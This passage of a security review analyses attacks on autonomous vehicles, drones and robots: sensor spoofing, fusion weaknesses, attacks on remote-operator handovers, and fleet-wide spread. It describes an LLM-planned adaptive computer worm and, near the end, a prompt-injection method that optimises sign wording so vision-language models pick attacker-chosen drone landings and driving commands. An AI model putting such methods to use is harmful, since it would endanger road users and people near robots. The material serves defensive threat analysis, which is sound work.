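Bulusu classifies each disturbance by its origin, the layer where it appears and its type of effect. A forged satellite signal, for example, is adversarial, appears at the sensors and falsifies a value. This classification helps the analyst find gaps in a list of threats, but tracing the error through the system is what shows whether the false position will reach the steering.

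### A fake car, near and far

The LiDAR example of Zhang, Luo and colleagues shows why the conditions matter. An attacker uses a laser to make the van's LiDAR report a car ahead, and wants the van to brake hard. The graph contains two paths to that result:

| Step | Fake car close to the van | Moving fake car farther away |
|---|---|---|
| The LiDAR software detects a car | Difficult at less than 5 metres | Feasible with existing equipment |
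| Sensor fusion accepts it | Only if the LiDAR outweighs the camera | Only if the LiDAR outweighs the camera |
| The tracker follows it | Not needed | Needs at least medium continuity and a changing position |
| The predictor extends its path | Not needed | Needs high continuity |
| The van brakes hard | The object is already close | The predicted path brings it close |

A real car 5 metres away returns a dense cloud of points, but an attacker with a laser can produce only a limited number within a narrow angle. The direct path therefore fails at the first step against modern sensors and robust detectors.

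The longer path avoids this problem because the later modules produce part of the effect the attacker needs. If the fake car is missing from some scans, the tracker fills the gaps, which raises the continuity from medium to high. The predictor then extends the car's apparent movement into the future.

Suppose the van travels at 15 metres per second and the fake car at 5, 20 metres ahead in the next lane. Its centre is 3 metres to the side of the van's path, and in each of ten scans a second it appears 15 centimetres closer to that path. A simple predictor calculates

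*y*(*t* + *T*) = *y*(*t*) + *v*·*T*

where *y* is the sideways distance, *v* the sideways speed and *T* how far ahead the predictor looks. The apparent sideways speed is −1.5 metres per second, so after two seconds the fake car should be directly in the van's path. The van will have closed the 20-metre gap by then. The planner has good reason to brake now, although the attacker never had to fake anything at close range.

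Zhang, Luo and colleagues inferred this path from earlier results and did not test it with a laser. Their own study of Baidu's Apollo gives a reason to doubt it. Apollo smooths an object's movements before predicting them and may skip the prediction if the object is slow. On roads with clear lane markings, it relies mainly on the lanes. Earlier attacks deceived a neural predictor that Apollo uses only for close objects on roads without such markings. A steady drift might survive the smoothing, but the attack would have to be designed around these rules as well as the LiDAR.

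### What published attacks leave untested

The review covers 121 papers from 2015 to 2025 on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. It includes 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, but researchers had tested only 4 of them under sensor fusion. The other 55 might work against a vehicle that combines data from its sensors, but their published success rates are no evidence that they would.

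*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) used a different count and found a similar gap. Of 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles' perception, 41 manipulated the input to a sensor and only 6 dealt with fusion itself. Some studies recommend fusion as a defence against the attack they demonstrated, but do not test whether it would help.

Other conditions that attackers have to meet also receive little attention. Like attacks that hide an object, attacks on prediction have to last, and in one study it was much harder to sustain the error over six frames than to cause it once. Distance is another obstacle. Researchers have used physical objects to hide something from a LiDAR at 5 metres, but the effect weakened at closer range.

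Precise attacks often require information an attacker is unlikely to have. One published attack uses false satellite positions to distort how a vehicle corrects its LiDAR data for its own movement. To calculate those positions, the attacker needs the vehicle's current LiDAR image. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reasonably doubt that someone outside the vehicle could get it.

Simplified test systems can make an attack look stronger than it is. In one physical demonstration, objects placed around a parked car caused small LiDAR errors that led the prediction software to expect the car to move. Apollo would not have predicted a path for the parked car, because it was stationary.

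Some errors also need a particular traffic situation to cause harm. If the van stops detecting an obstacle directly in front of it, the error is almost always dangerous, but a misread speed-limit sign or a late detection may have no effect on an empty road.

These obstacles multiply. If *E*₁ to *E*ₙ are the errors along a path, the chance of harm through that path is

P(harm) = P(*E*₁) · P(*E*₂ | *E*₁) · … · P(harm | *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ)

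Suppose an attack deceives the LiDAR detector 80 per cent of the time. If fusion accepts 30 per cent of those errors, the tracker follows 90 per cent of the errors that fusion accepts, and half of the resulting tracks make the van brake, the attack succeeds 11 per cent of the time. A paper that tests only the detector will report 80 per cent. But an attacker who designs the false object to get through fusion in 90 per cent of cases raises the overall rate to 32 per cent, so a manufacturer cannot treat the 11 per cent as a fixed property of the van.

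### Three experiments on recorded drives

Using the graphs, Zhang, Luo and colleagues also found 12 combinations of errors that earlier research had overlooked. In one, an attacker would exploit an overcautious planner, as the cardboard boxes did, but by making the vehicle detect roadside objects that aren't there. In another, an attacker would chain several sensor attacks to keep a vehicle stuck at a junction.

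They tried three of the twelve on nuScenes, a public collection of camera, LiDAR and radar recordings from real drives. Their test system combined a detector that merges camera and LiDAR data (BEVFusion), a tracker (AB3DMOT) and a predictor (Trajectron++).

The first experiment changed a nearby vehicle's label from "car" to "motorcycle". The tracker handles each type of object separately, so it started a new track for the motorcycle. After half a second it deleted the car's track, including the record of its movement. The new track was still too short for the predictor to use, so the system had no prediction for a real vehicle close by, even though the detector had detected it throughout. An attacker who can change a label may therefore not need to hide the object, which usually requires a more precise and sustained attack. Apollo and Autoware also use an object's type in tracking, but the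 effect depends on the tracker.

The second experiment delayed the LiDAR data by one second while the camera images arrived on time. The detector, BEVFusion, merged current images with old scans, put objects in the wrong places and missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. A car travelling at 15 metres per second is already 15 metres past the point where a one-second-old scan was taken. A one-second delay is plausible given the delays in published latency attacks, but BEVFusion is unusually sensitive to late LiDAR data.

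In the third, the researchers shifted the vehicle's estimate of its position by less than a metre. This also shifted the positions the software calculated for every other road user. With one such shift, the predictor forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the test vehicle, although detection and tracking were working correctly. An attacker might produce an error of this size with false satellite signals, without placing any object on the road.

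These experiments all used recorded driving data rather than road tests. The researchers changed the data directly, which assumes that a physical attack could cause the wrong label, the delay or the position error. The software ended at prediction and had no planner to decide whether to brake, and the vehicle in a recording cannot react anyway. The paper gives an example of each effect but no success rates, so the experiments are good evidence that these links between modules exist but do not show how often an attacker could use them.

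### Two readings of fusion and feedback

This research can be read as reassuring, because fusion, tracking and feedback remove many errors before they affect the vehicle's motion. In most of the recorded stretches of driving that Shen and colleagues examined, for instance, false satellite positions could not make Apollo leave the road. Xiao and colleagues add that neural networks tolerate a good deal of random noise and that feedback makes false measurements easier to detect.

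Xiao and colleagues examine closed-loop control, sensor fusion and intelligent perception, and argue that none is a complete defence. Feedback control corrects for whatever error the sensor reports, even a false one. For example, a camera stabiliser with a disturbed motion sensor corrects for movements that did not happen, which shakes the camera.

Fusion has a similar weakness because the sensors rarely have equal influence. Researchers falsified the output of a system that calculates a machine's tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer by spoofing one dominant sensor. In intelligent perception, a neural network may detect a vehicle from a small cluster of laser points that a person wouldn't recognize as anything.

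The two readings are compatible. The first describes what usually happens to an attack designed for one component, and the second describes what an attacker can do after studying the whole system. A manufacturer that has tested only attacks designed for one component knows little about what such an attacker could do.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five programs that combine a camera with radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. Using nuScenes recordings, they simulated eight disturbances of the camera, such as blur or an extra lens in front of it, and three of the radar data. Moderate camera disturbances severely reduced performance in both tasks, even though the radar data were intact. Disturbing the radar data had much less effect, especially on object detection.

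Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the programs relying mainly on the dense camera image and filtering the sparse radar points or giving them less weight. Some of the apparent resistance to radar attacks may therefore only reflect how little the software uses the radar. If so, the radar cannot compensate when the van's camera fails. The tests disturbed one sensor at a time and did not include a moving vehicle, so they cannot show whether the lower accuracy would have caused a crash.

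Khan and colleagues also used a digital simulation, in which they attacked both sensors in a fused system by aiming an infrared laser at the camera and adding false LiDAR points. They report that the combined attack made the system detect a phantom object with high confidence, and that defences for a single sensor would miss the object. On a road, the attacker would have to keep both signals aligned with a moving vehicle.

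### When the vehicle can react

Stronger evidence comes from closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's reaction changes what its sensors measure next. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) describes in full the mirror tests on a car running Autoware. The software drove the car towards a turn at 8 km/h, and the mirrors made it detect a nonexistent vehicle. In every successful attack, the planner stopped the car.

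In one arrangement, the phantom appeared only when the car was a few metres from the mirrors, and the car stopped abruptly. This is the direct path in the LiDAR example, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues considered impractical for a laser. A mirror returns the LiDAR's own pulses, so it does not have to generate points. Analysts who mark a path as blocked should therefore record which attack it is blocked for, or they may miss an easier way to cause the same error.

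Yahia and colleagues then recreated the effect in the CARLA simulator, with a second vehicle following the attacked car. The attacked car braked from more than 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the vehicle behind hit it in all three arrangements they list. A simple distance-keeping program controlled the second vehicle, so this is weak evidence about how often such an attack would cause a collision in traffic.

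The detector in the real car also used only LiDAR. A thermal camera showed nothing unusual where the phantom appeared, which suggests that comparing sensors could have exposed it. The team proposed comparing LiDAR with cameras or radar but did not test whether this would have prevented the stop. In other trials, a mirror made a traffic cone disappear from the car's map of obstacles. Missing an obstacle could be more dangerous than braking needlessly, but the closed-loop driving tests covered only phantom objects.

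Nguyen and colleagues tested small laboratory cars that steered by a single camera at 1 to 2 metres per second. When a projector cast false lane lines on the track, the cars steered far from their normal course, while the software ran at its usual speed. The cars had no second sensor to check the camera against, so almost nothing stopped the error from reaching the wheels. Slowing the software down had little effect on steering, but this may not hold for a van at 15 metres per second, which travels roughly ten times as far during the same delay.

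*SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports localisation experiments on full-size ground vehicles in which laser spoofing caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in three widely used LiDAR-based algorithms. These errors are larger than the width of a typical lane and far larger than the shift of less than a metre in the nuScenes experiment. LiDAR positions also usually corrected the false satellite signals in Shen's tests of Apollo. However, the *SLAMSpoof* errors were in LiDAR-based position estimates, and a vehicle that also used satellite navigation might have rejected them.

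*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examines attacks on cars that share what they perceive, in which the attacker falsifies some of the shared data. Tests on recordings first showed that this caused wrong predictions. In the CARLA simulator, where the victim could react, the attack caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads and slowed the car by 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. A second attack made a stationary vehicle appear to be outside the victim's lane. It delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases, and in the worst one the car was still travelling at 22 km/h with a tenth of a second left before impact. In the other six, the driving system apparently braked in time despite the false data. The paper's defence detected the attack in all 22 runs, though an attacker who knew about the defence might be able to evade it.

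None of these tests combined a physical attack with a full-size moving vehicle that cross-checks its camera against its LiDAR. They do show that feedback offers no general protection, since the mirrors and the shared data both made vehicles brake. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends treating simulation, tests with real hardware connected to a simulation, and physical trials as separate kinds of evidence. This is useful here because a collision in CARLA and a real car stopping at 8 km/h are evidence for different claims. A manufacturer could use the simulated collision to decide which attacks to try on a test track.

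### How well the graphs work

Zhang, Luo and colleagues asked 15 experts in autonomous vehicle security to assess their graphs. Each reviewed the graph of an attack paper they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated the graph correct or largely correct on each of six aspects of correctness, and all of them thought it sufficiently represented the path of the error. Eleven estimated that an expert could draw such a graph for a familiar paper in less than an hour.

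The graphs' handling of uncertainty got the lowest rating, with only 8 of the 15 (53 per cent) finding it good enough. An SEPG cannot represent the probabilities in the calculation above, so a path that succeeds once in ten attempts can look the same as one that succeeds nine times in ten. An analyst choosing between two repairs needs to know the difference. Zhang, Luo and colleagues deliberately kept the graphs simple and recommend using them alongside realistic experiments.

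Another limit of the study is that people who know an attack paper can judge whether a graph represents it faithfully, but they may approve a graph of an unrealistic result if the paper's test system was too simple. Nobody has yet drawn graphs for a set of untested attacks, carried out the attacks on a vehicle and counted how many of the graphs' predictions were right.

Language models can do much of the drawing. The team gave several models the definition of an SEPG and the full text of a paper, but no example graph. It then used GPT-5 Thinking, a model from 2025, to produce graphs for all the papers in its comparison, and judged the results itself. Every graph contained a complete chain from attack to impact. Between 65 and 70 per cent had no structural errors, 25 to 30 per cent had one or two, and at most 5 per cent had more.

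Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the kind of mistake also matters. The models sometimes invented nodes or links that the paper did not support. An invented link wastes some of an engineer's time, but a missing one can make a dangerous attack look harmless, and a graph with one complete chain does not show that a second path is missing. The models seldom found errors in graphs drawn by people, so they cannot yet replace a second expert. The team judged 80 to 100 per cent of the stronger attacks that the model proposed to be reasonable, but nobody carried them out.

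### What the graphs leave out

The review covers attacks on the sensors of a single vehicle with separate modules for perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control. It excludes network attacks on connected vehicles, such as the falsified shared data in the CARLA tests. It also does not systematically examine whether attacks would avoid detection, so a path may be open on the graph even though a fault detector would raise an alarm partway along it.

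The list of error nodes also ends with planning, with none for the controller or the actuators. This works reasonably well for a van, whose planner decides when to brake. On a drone, false gyroscope readings can reach the motors through the innermost control loop without involving the planner. The review nevertheless describes sound attacks on inertial sensors as leading to a planning error and then a collision. An analyst applying the method to a drone should add nodes for the rate controller and the motors, or the graph will miss the fastest path to a crash.

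End-to-end driving systems, in which one network turns sensor data into a trajectory or steering commands, are also excluded, as are systems built on foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data. These systems may have no separate tracker or predictor where an engineer could measure the error, so the graph might contain only a camera image, one large network and a collision. Attacks on them can also succeed despite feedback. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports closed-loop attacks on two versions of a driving model that reasons in words before it acts. Attempts to manipulate the planned path succeeded in 72 per cent of cases against Alpamayo 1 and 48 per cent against the newer Alpamayo 1.5.

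## Less human supervision: what the analysis has to add

On a supervised machine, a person may still stop an error that has got past fusion, tracking and planning. A safety driver brakes when the van steers towards the kerb, or a remote operator refuses it permission to proceed. An analysis can rely on such people without mentioning them. As they move from in the loop to on the loop and then out of it, four assumptions fail:

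| Assumption | Analysis to add |
|---|---|
| Somebody notices absurd data | A list of the checks people used to make, and an adversarial test of whatever replaces each one |
| Somebody can take over in time | A time budget for each hazard, and a threat analysis of the handover |
| The system stays as tested | A condition under which each result expires |
| One machine fails alone | A map of what the machines share and how an attack could spread between them |

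The Department of Defense guidebook lists little or no human oversight among exploitable vulnerabilities, because the system may lack the operator's traditional "sanity check" on information. It also lists data links that an adversary can block or falsify, and learned components that small changes in their input can mislead. These weaknesses make each other worse, because there may be no operator to catch a false message or image.

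The guidebook is advice for military test teams and not a directive, so applying it to a delivery van goes beyond its purpose. It also acknowledges that few proven techniques exist for testing these weaknesses. It names 13 methods that can help, but naming them is not evidence that they would catch a determined attacker.

### Absurd data that nobody questions

A delivery driver makes many checks that no engineer ever specified. The analysts can ride along with drivers, write these checks down and ask what will replace each one:

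| What a driver would notice | Possible replacement | How an attacker might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The street does not match the position on the map | Compare buildings in the camera image with the map | Falsify the map as well |
| A stop sign is only a picture in a shop window | Compare signs with the map | Put the picture where a temporary sign would be plausible |
| The van has waited ten minutes at an empty junction | A timer that alerts the company | Block the radio link |
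| Thirty orders lead to the same closed road | Compare orders with road closures | Spread the orders over several days |

The last column matters most. A replacement adds little if the attacker can falsify it along with the original data.

For adversarial testing, the guidebook recommends using simulated adversaries to probe the machine for weaknesses, then evaluating the consequences. Testers should repeat this with different kinds of attack as they learn more about the system, and verify each layer of defence. On the van, they could falsify one source of data at a time, then a source and its check together.

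Analysts also need to record every human intervention. Suppose an autonomous van handles 30 of 40 simulated attacks by itself, an operator prevents a collision in 8, and 2 end in a collision. If analysts count only the outcomes, the success rate is 95 per cent, but without the operator it would be 75 per cent. A company that removed its operators because of the first figure would have five times as many collisions under the same attacks.

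Adversarial tests depend on the testers' idea of the adversary, which the guidebook lists as a limitation. For example, a team of software specialists might never think of putting a picture in a shop window.

### Too late to take over

An operator can prevent a collision only if

*t*(alert) + *t*(connect) + *t*(understand) + *t*(command) ≤ *t*(harm)

Suppose the van needs half a second to raise an alert and a second to connect, the operator needs 8 seconds to understand the scene, and the command takes another half second to arrive. At 15 metres per second, the van travels 150 metres in those 10 seconds. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the van reaches them in 1.7 seconds unless it brakes by itself. The analysis should therefore not rely on the operator to prevent that collision. An operator might still prevent a collision if the van stops on tram tracks two minutes before the next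 tram.

The operator's level of control also varies. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the industry's standard definition of remote assistance, in which a distant person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle facing a situation it cannot manage. The vehicle still steers and brakes itself, whereas in remote driving the person sends the driving commands. According to SOFX's *AV Companies Hid Their Human Backstop From the Public, Senate Report Finds* (2026), Tesla was the only one of seven US companies to authorise its remote assistants to drive directly.

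The Senate inquiry behind that report found that connection delays differed between companies, which apparently decide for themselves how much delay is safe. None of the companies disclosed how often its remote assistants intervene. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, about one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Senator Markey's office, which ran the inquiry, announced legislation on connection delays and on operators' location and qualifications.

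### The San Francisco blackout

One assistant for 43 robotaxis is enough only while few of them need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dead lights as an all-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

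According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so the total overstates the effect of the dark lights.

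The same arithmetic applies to an attack, although nobody attacked Waymo. Suppose a van company has ten operators who each need 30 seconds per request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. If the vans normally send 15 a minute, an attacker who causes ten more a minute makes the backlog grow by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 requests are waiting, and a new request will wait five minutes for an answer. The attacker could create the extra requests by putting ambiguous objects beside busy routes, without tampering with a van or the radio link.

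Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests. It can also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests. A van company could also rank requests by danger, so that a van on a level crossing does not wait behind one that needs help with a parked bicycle.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if assistants handle each vehicle separately. Analyzing one van at a time would also miss this problem.

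First responders can also end up doing the operator's work. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes incidents in which they had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand. The threat analysis should therefore consider who else could use the controls that let first responders move a vehicle.

### Attacks on the handover

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) breaks a handover between a vehicle and a remote operator into steps, based on interviews with experts. Each step gives an attacker something to interfere with:

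| Step | Interference | Possible effect on the van |
|---|---|---|
| The van asks for help | Blocked or excessive requests | It waits in a junction |
| The operator assesses the scene | Delayed or substituted video | The operator approves a crossing that is not empty |
| The operator sends advice or commands | A forged or repeated message | The van moves after the scene has changed |
| The operator returns control | A false confirmation | The operator disconnects before the van is ready to drive |

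Even a genuine message can be dangerous if its meaning is unclear. *When Stopping Fails* calls for a formal definition of guidance that a vehicle can interpret without ambiguity. For example, "go" might mean "go now" or "go when the crossing is clear". The second meaning is much safer because the vehicle must still check for pedestrians, so a forged message gives an attacker less control.

Attackers can also target the operator. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, lists attacks that change what an operator's headset displays, alter the delay or cause motion sickness. A robot could take control back from an impaired operator, but an attacker might then cause the impairment deliberately to remove the person and face a less capable autonomous system. The survey therefore recommends that such transfers of control be hard to trigger deliberately, keep the robot stable,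 match the severity of the impairment and let the operator take control again.

These defences are still research goals. The survey cites a method for detecting motion sickness that scored 91.1 per cent, but it was tested on people sitting in virtual reality, not controlling a robot. An operator at an ordinary screen is probably less exposed to motion sickness, but just as exposed to false or delayed video.

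Each time control of the van is transferred, analysts should ask who has control, how both sides know, and what happens if the link fails at that moment. They should also test whether an attacker can force a transfer. For example, if jamming the radio link makes the van switch to a cautious mode that stops at every junction, an attacker can use jamming to block the street.

### What an attacker loses when the operator leaves

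These attacks on operators are also an argument for removing the operators. Operators are slow and can misread a scene, and an attacker can reach them through a stolen password, a bribe or a false video image. Without operators, delayed video could not mislead anyone and requests would not queue up. Waymo's response to the blackout partly supports this view, since marking the area without power reduces how often its cars consult people.

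A control room also concentrates risk. Senator Edward Markey warned that hostile actors might physically take over assistance centres abroad and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", as quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). His warning overstates the danger where staff can only advise a vehicle that continues to brake for obstacles, but bad advice to thousands of vehicles at once could still block a city.

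Removing the operator closes these routes only if the company also removes the connection the operator used. A company that dismisses its operators but keeps a remote function for emergencies leaves the routes open, possibly with fewer people watching them. Attacks on sensors and perception remain possible, and nobody is there to question the results.

The analysis is more useful if it examines each of the operator's powers separately. Remote steering lets an intruder drive the van at people, and a company that can send a recovery crew may not need remote steering. The power to confirm that a junction is clear is much less dangerous if the van ignores the confirmation whenever its own sensors detect somebody in the way. An order that stops every van at once could prevent accidents after a faulty update, but an intruder could use it to strand the whole fleet, so it should probably require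 two people to approve it. Most companies would do better to limit operators' powers in this way than to remove the operators.

### When test results expire

A test result applies to the system the testers examined. Hamad and colleagues explain that the manufacturer of a modern vehicle can replace its software after production or move it to different hardware. If a control unit fails, for example, another computer may take over its program. The analysts may have shown that an intruder in the van's parcel-locker software could not reach the brakes because the locker and brake software ran on separate computers. If an update puts both on one computer, that result no longer holds, even though neither program has changed.

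Each result should therefore state what it depends on. The company can then decide in advance which changes require a new analysis:

| Change | What the analysts need to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new perception model | Tests with misleading objects, and measurements of computing time |
| A different sensor or supplier | Tests of its response to sound, light and radio interference |
| New types of road, or a new city | The search for dangerous scenarios |
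| More vans for each operator | Takeover times and the calculation of the queue |
| A newly published attack | Feasibility ratings of every path that could use it |
| An event nobody can explain | Whatever assumption it seems to contradict |

A fix can introduce a new vulnerability. If a company lets its control room mark an area as being without power, an intruder might forge that message. Analysts should ask whether a false marker could cause a van to treat a traffic light it cannot see as if it had no power.

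Companies and regulators disagree about such triggers. The California commission asked whether operators should repeat a "30-day attestation" when they change their operational design domain in ways that affect passenger safety. The requirement is meant to ensure that a fleet gains road experience before it carries passengers. Waymo opposed repeating it, arguing that established operators already have that experience. This is reasonable for a slightly larger service area, but freeways add higher speeds and different kinds of road closure. Ten months later, three Waymo cars entered the construction closure on Route 101 despite the company's experience. Another attestation might not have prevented this. An analysis of what freeways would change would have been more likely to, because it would have had to consider how crews close them.

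Incident-free driving also produces evidence slowly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure occurs on fewer than one trip in *N*, a fleet needs about 3*N* trips without that failure. For a rate of one in 100,000, a fleet that makes 20,000 trips a day needs 300,000 trips, or 15 days. If it receives new driving software every two weeks, no version accumulates enough trips. The company can carry evidence over from the old version only if it can show that the update does not affect the failure. The calculation also applies only to ordinary traffic, not to an adversary who looks for the failure.

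A system that keeps learning while in use changes without any update. The guidebook says that test results for such a system provide only a "snapshot". Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which may affect how it drives on other brown ground. It also warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new lessons replace nearly all of the original training. A van that learns from daily deliveries might forget how to handle a level crossing it meets twice a year.

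An adversary could exploit such a van's learning, for example by repeatedly obstructing one street until the van avoided the whole neighbourhood. It is safer to switch off learning in the vans, train each new version centrally, and test it on a fixed set of rare and hostile situations before releasing it. The vans then adapt more slowly, but it is clear which version the tests cover.

Testing also has to continue after the customer has accepted the machine because, according to the guidebook, complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many serious failures are very rare. The guidebook recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic conditions, and red teams, which are testers who attack the system in service. The van company could have a red team attack a few vans at night on a closed site, using the current software and the real control room. This takes staff and vehicles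 out of service, and the monitoring data also need protection because they would show an intruder where the vans perform poorly.

### False reports from other vehicles

In cooperative perception, vehicles share what they detect by radio. If a lorry hides a pedestrian from a van, a car on the other side can report the pedestrian to the van. A digital signature on the report cannot prove that the pedestrian exists, and in simulations, falsified reports have made cars brake without reason.

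Comparing reports from several vehicles helps only if the vehicles are real. In a Sybil attack, one adversary pretends to be many vehicles. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) cites experiments that confirmed this attack on real vehicle radio channels. If three real cars report a clear road and an attacker invents five that report an obstacle, a van that follows the majority will brake.

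The paper points out that stricter filtering only replaces one failure with another if it discards a genuine emergency-braking message in order to stop a false one. The van could instead let reports slow it down, but never let them delete an object that its own sensors detect or make it pass the lorry faster than it would without a radio. An attacker can then delay the van but cannot use false reports to hide a visible pedestrian. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) presents a framework for closed-loop tests of attacks on connected vehicles, and such tests could show how much delay this rule allows.

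### From one drone to the control station

A ground station normally trusts its drones. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station*, summarises a talk in which the security researcher Nick Aleks described reversing the usual direction of attack by infecting one drone and using its established connection to compromise other drones or the station itself. Aleks also disclosed vulnerabilities in the MAVLink protocol. Laskov gives no success rates, so an analyst should treat this as a route to test, not a measured risk.

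An attack on the station through a drone matters because drones are easier to reach than a locked control room. Somebody could capture a drone, alter it and let it return. The station should therefore check data from its own drones as carefully as data from an unknown source.

Analysts can apply the same reasoning to the vans by listing everything the vans share, such as the update server, the map, the depot's wireless network and any passwords. For each item, they ask how many vans an intruder could reach through it after compromising one. If all the vans use the same password, as the robotic lawnmowers did, the intruder could reach the whole fleet.

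### Worms that plan their own attacks

A computer worm copies itself from one machine to the next. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit stops them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to plan a separate attack on each machine. The model is freely available and small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The worm installs a copy of the model on each infected computer that has such a processor, and infected machines without one send their queries to those copies. The attacker therefore pays nothing for each further infection, and no AI company can switch the worm off.

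The researchers released the worm 15 times in an isolated network of 33 machines, which included Linux and Windows computers and smart devices. They had given every machine a common, realistic weakness. In seven days without human help, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. It also exploited three flaws published after the model's training ended, by reading the public warnings about them.

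This is strong evidence that such worms can work against ordinary, poorly protected networks, but it is less informative about well-maintained ones. The worm was also slow, taking about five days to infect half the machines, according to Gizmodo's *A fundamentally new threat*. The researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so a real one might be harder to notice.

None of the machines was described as a vehicle or drone. The step from compromised computers to dangerous movement is so far a projection. Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior* (2026) quotes a security expert discussing it for cars and drones. *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Barrett, 2026) also reports a forecast, Anthropic's warning that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap connected devices. The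 closest demonstration on robots is Laflamme's use of one G1 humanoid to attack another, and a person had planned that attack.

A worm would have to do more on a van than on an office computer. To cause a collision deliberately, it would need to get past the gateway and produce commands that the brakes or steering accept. It could do harm sooner by accident, because running its own model on the self-driving computer's graphics processors might slow perception enough to make the van brake late. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a company could measure it safely by running a harmless program of the same size on a stationary van.

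Analysts can also estimate whether an infection would spread. If each infected van can contact *c* others and succeeds with probability *p*, it infects on average

*R* = *c* · *p*

With 20 contacts and a success rate of 10 per cent, *R* is 2. The number of new infections doubles with each generation, and after five generations the worm has reached about 63 vans. With 5 contacts, *R* is 0.5, and an outbreak that starts with one van infects an average of two, including the first, before it dies out.

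Patching lowers *p*, but perhaps not by much against a worm that can look for another weakness. Isolation lowers *c* whichever weakness the worm exploits. Most delivery vans don't need to connect directly to each other, so the depot's network can block those connections and let each van reach only the company's servers. A worm would then have to go through a server to reach the next van, so the company can concentrate its monitoring on the servers.

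## Robots controlled by language and vision-language-action models

A self-driving van's planner may have no rule for a road worker's handwritten sign directing it around a hole. A large language model can read the sign and work out what to do, which is one reason engineers are adding such models to vehicles, drones and household robots. But an attacker could also write a sign to misdirect the van.

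### Two designs

In one design, a language model makes the plan and conventional software carries it out. In *R³* (2026), for example, the model receives a camera image, the overall goal and its own previous answer, and returns one short instruction, such as pushing the green star into the yellow pentagon. Lower-level software turns this instruction into movement and accepts only a few kinds of instruction.

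The other design is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. Engineers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. At each step, the model may output seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one to open or close it.

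| | Language model with skills | VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Between the image and the motors | A written plan or a call to a skill | Nothing that an engineer can read |
| Text in the scene | Can replace the plan | Matters only if the network responds to language |
| A small change in the image | Has an effect if it changes the plan | Can change every movement |
| Refusing a request | Possible in words | Usually possible only by not moving |

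Some VLAs hardly respond to language. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested one on six tasks with the same objects in the same places, so only the instruction distinguished the tasks. The robot always made the same movement and completed none of them. False instructions would have little effect on this robot, but it also can't follow genuine ones. The paper's method raised success to 50 per cent, but a robot that follows instructions better is also easier to misdirect with false ones.

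Both designs still have the ordinary weaknesses of robots outside the model, so the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) also covers middleware, networks and cloud services.

### Signs that act as instructions

Prompt injection means placing text where a language model will treat it as an instruction, although the writer has no authority to give one. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, did this with signs. Their attacker cannot see inside the model but can send it queries, and knows its task and standing instructions. A program searches for the wording *w* and appearance θ that work on as many of *n* images as possible:

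maximise (1/*n*) · Σ 1[*f*(*p*, *I*ᵢ with sign (*w*, θ)) = *y*]

Here *f* is the model, *p* its standing instructions, *I*ᵢ an image and *y* the command the attacker wants. The bracket counts as 1 when the model gives that command and 0 otherwise. The researchers then tested the signs on images that the search had not used:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
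|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Choosing a driving command | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a police car from a drone | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

Wording mattered more than appearance. On the images used in the search, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof, as the attacker intended, in 6 per cent of cases with poor wording in optimised colours, 26 per cent with good wording in plain colours, and 73 per cent with both optimised.

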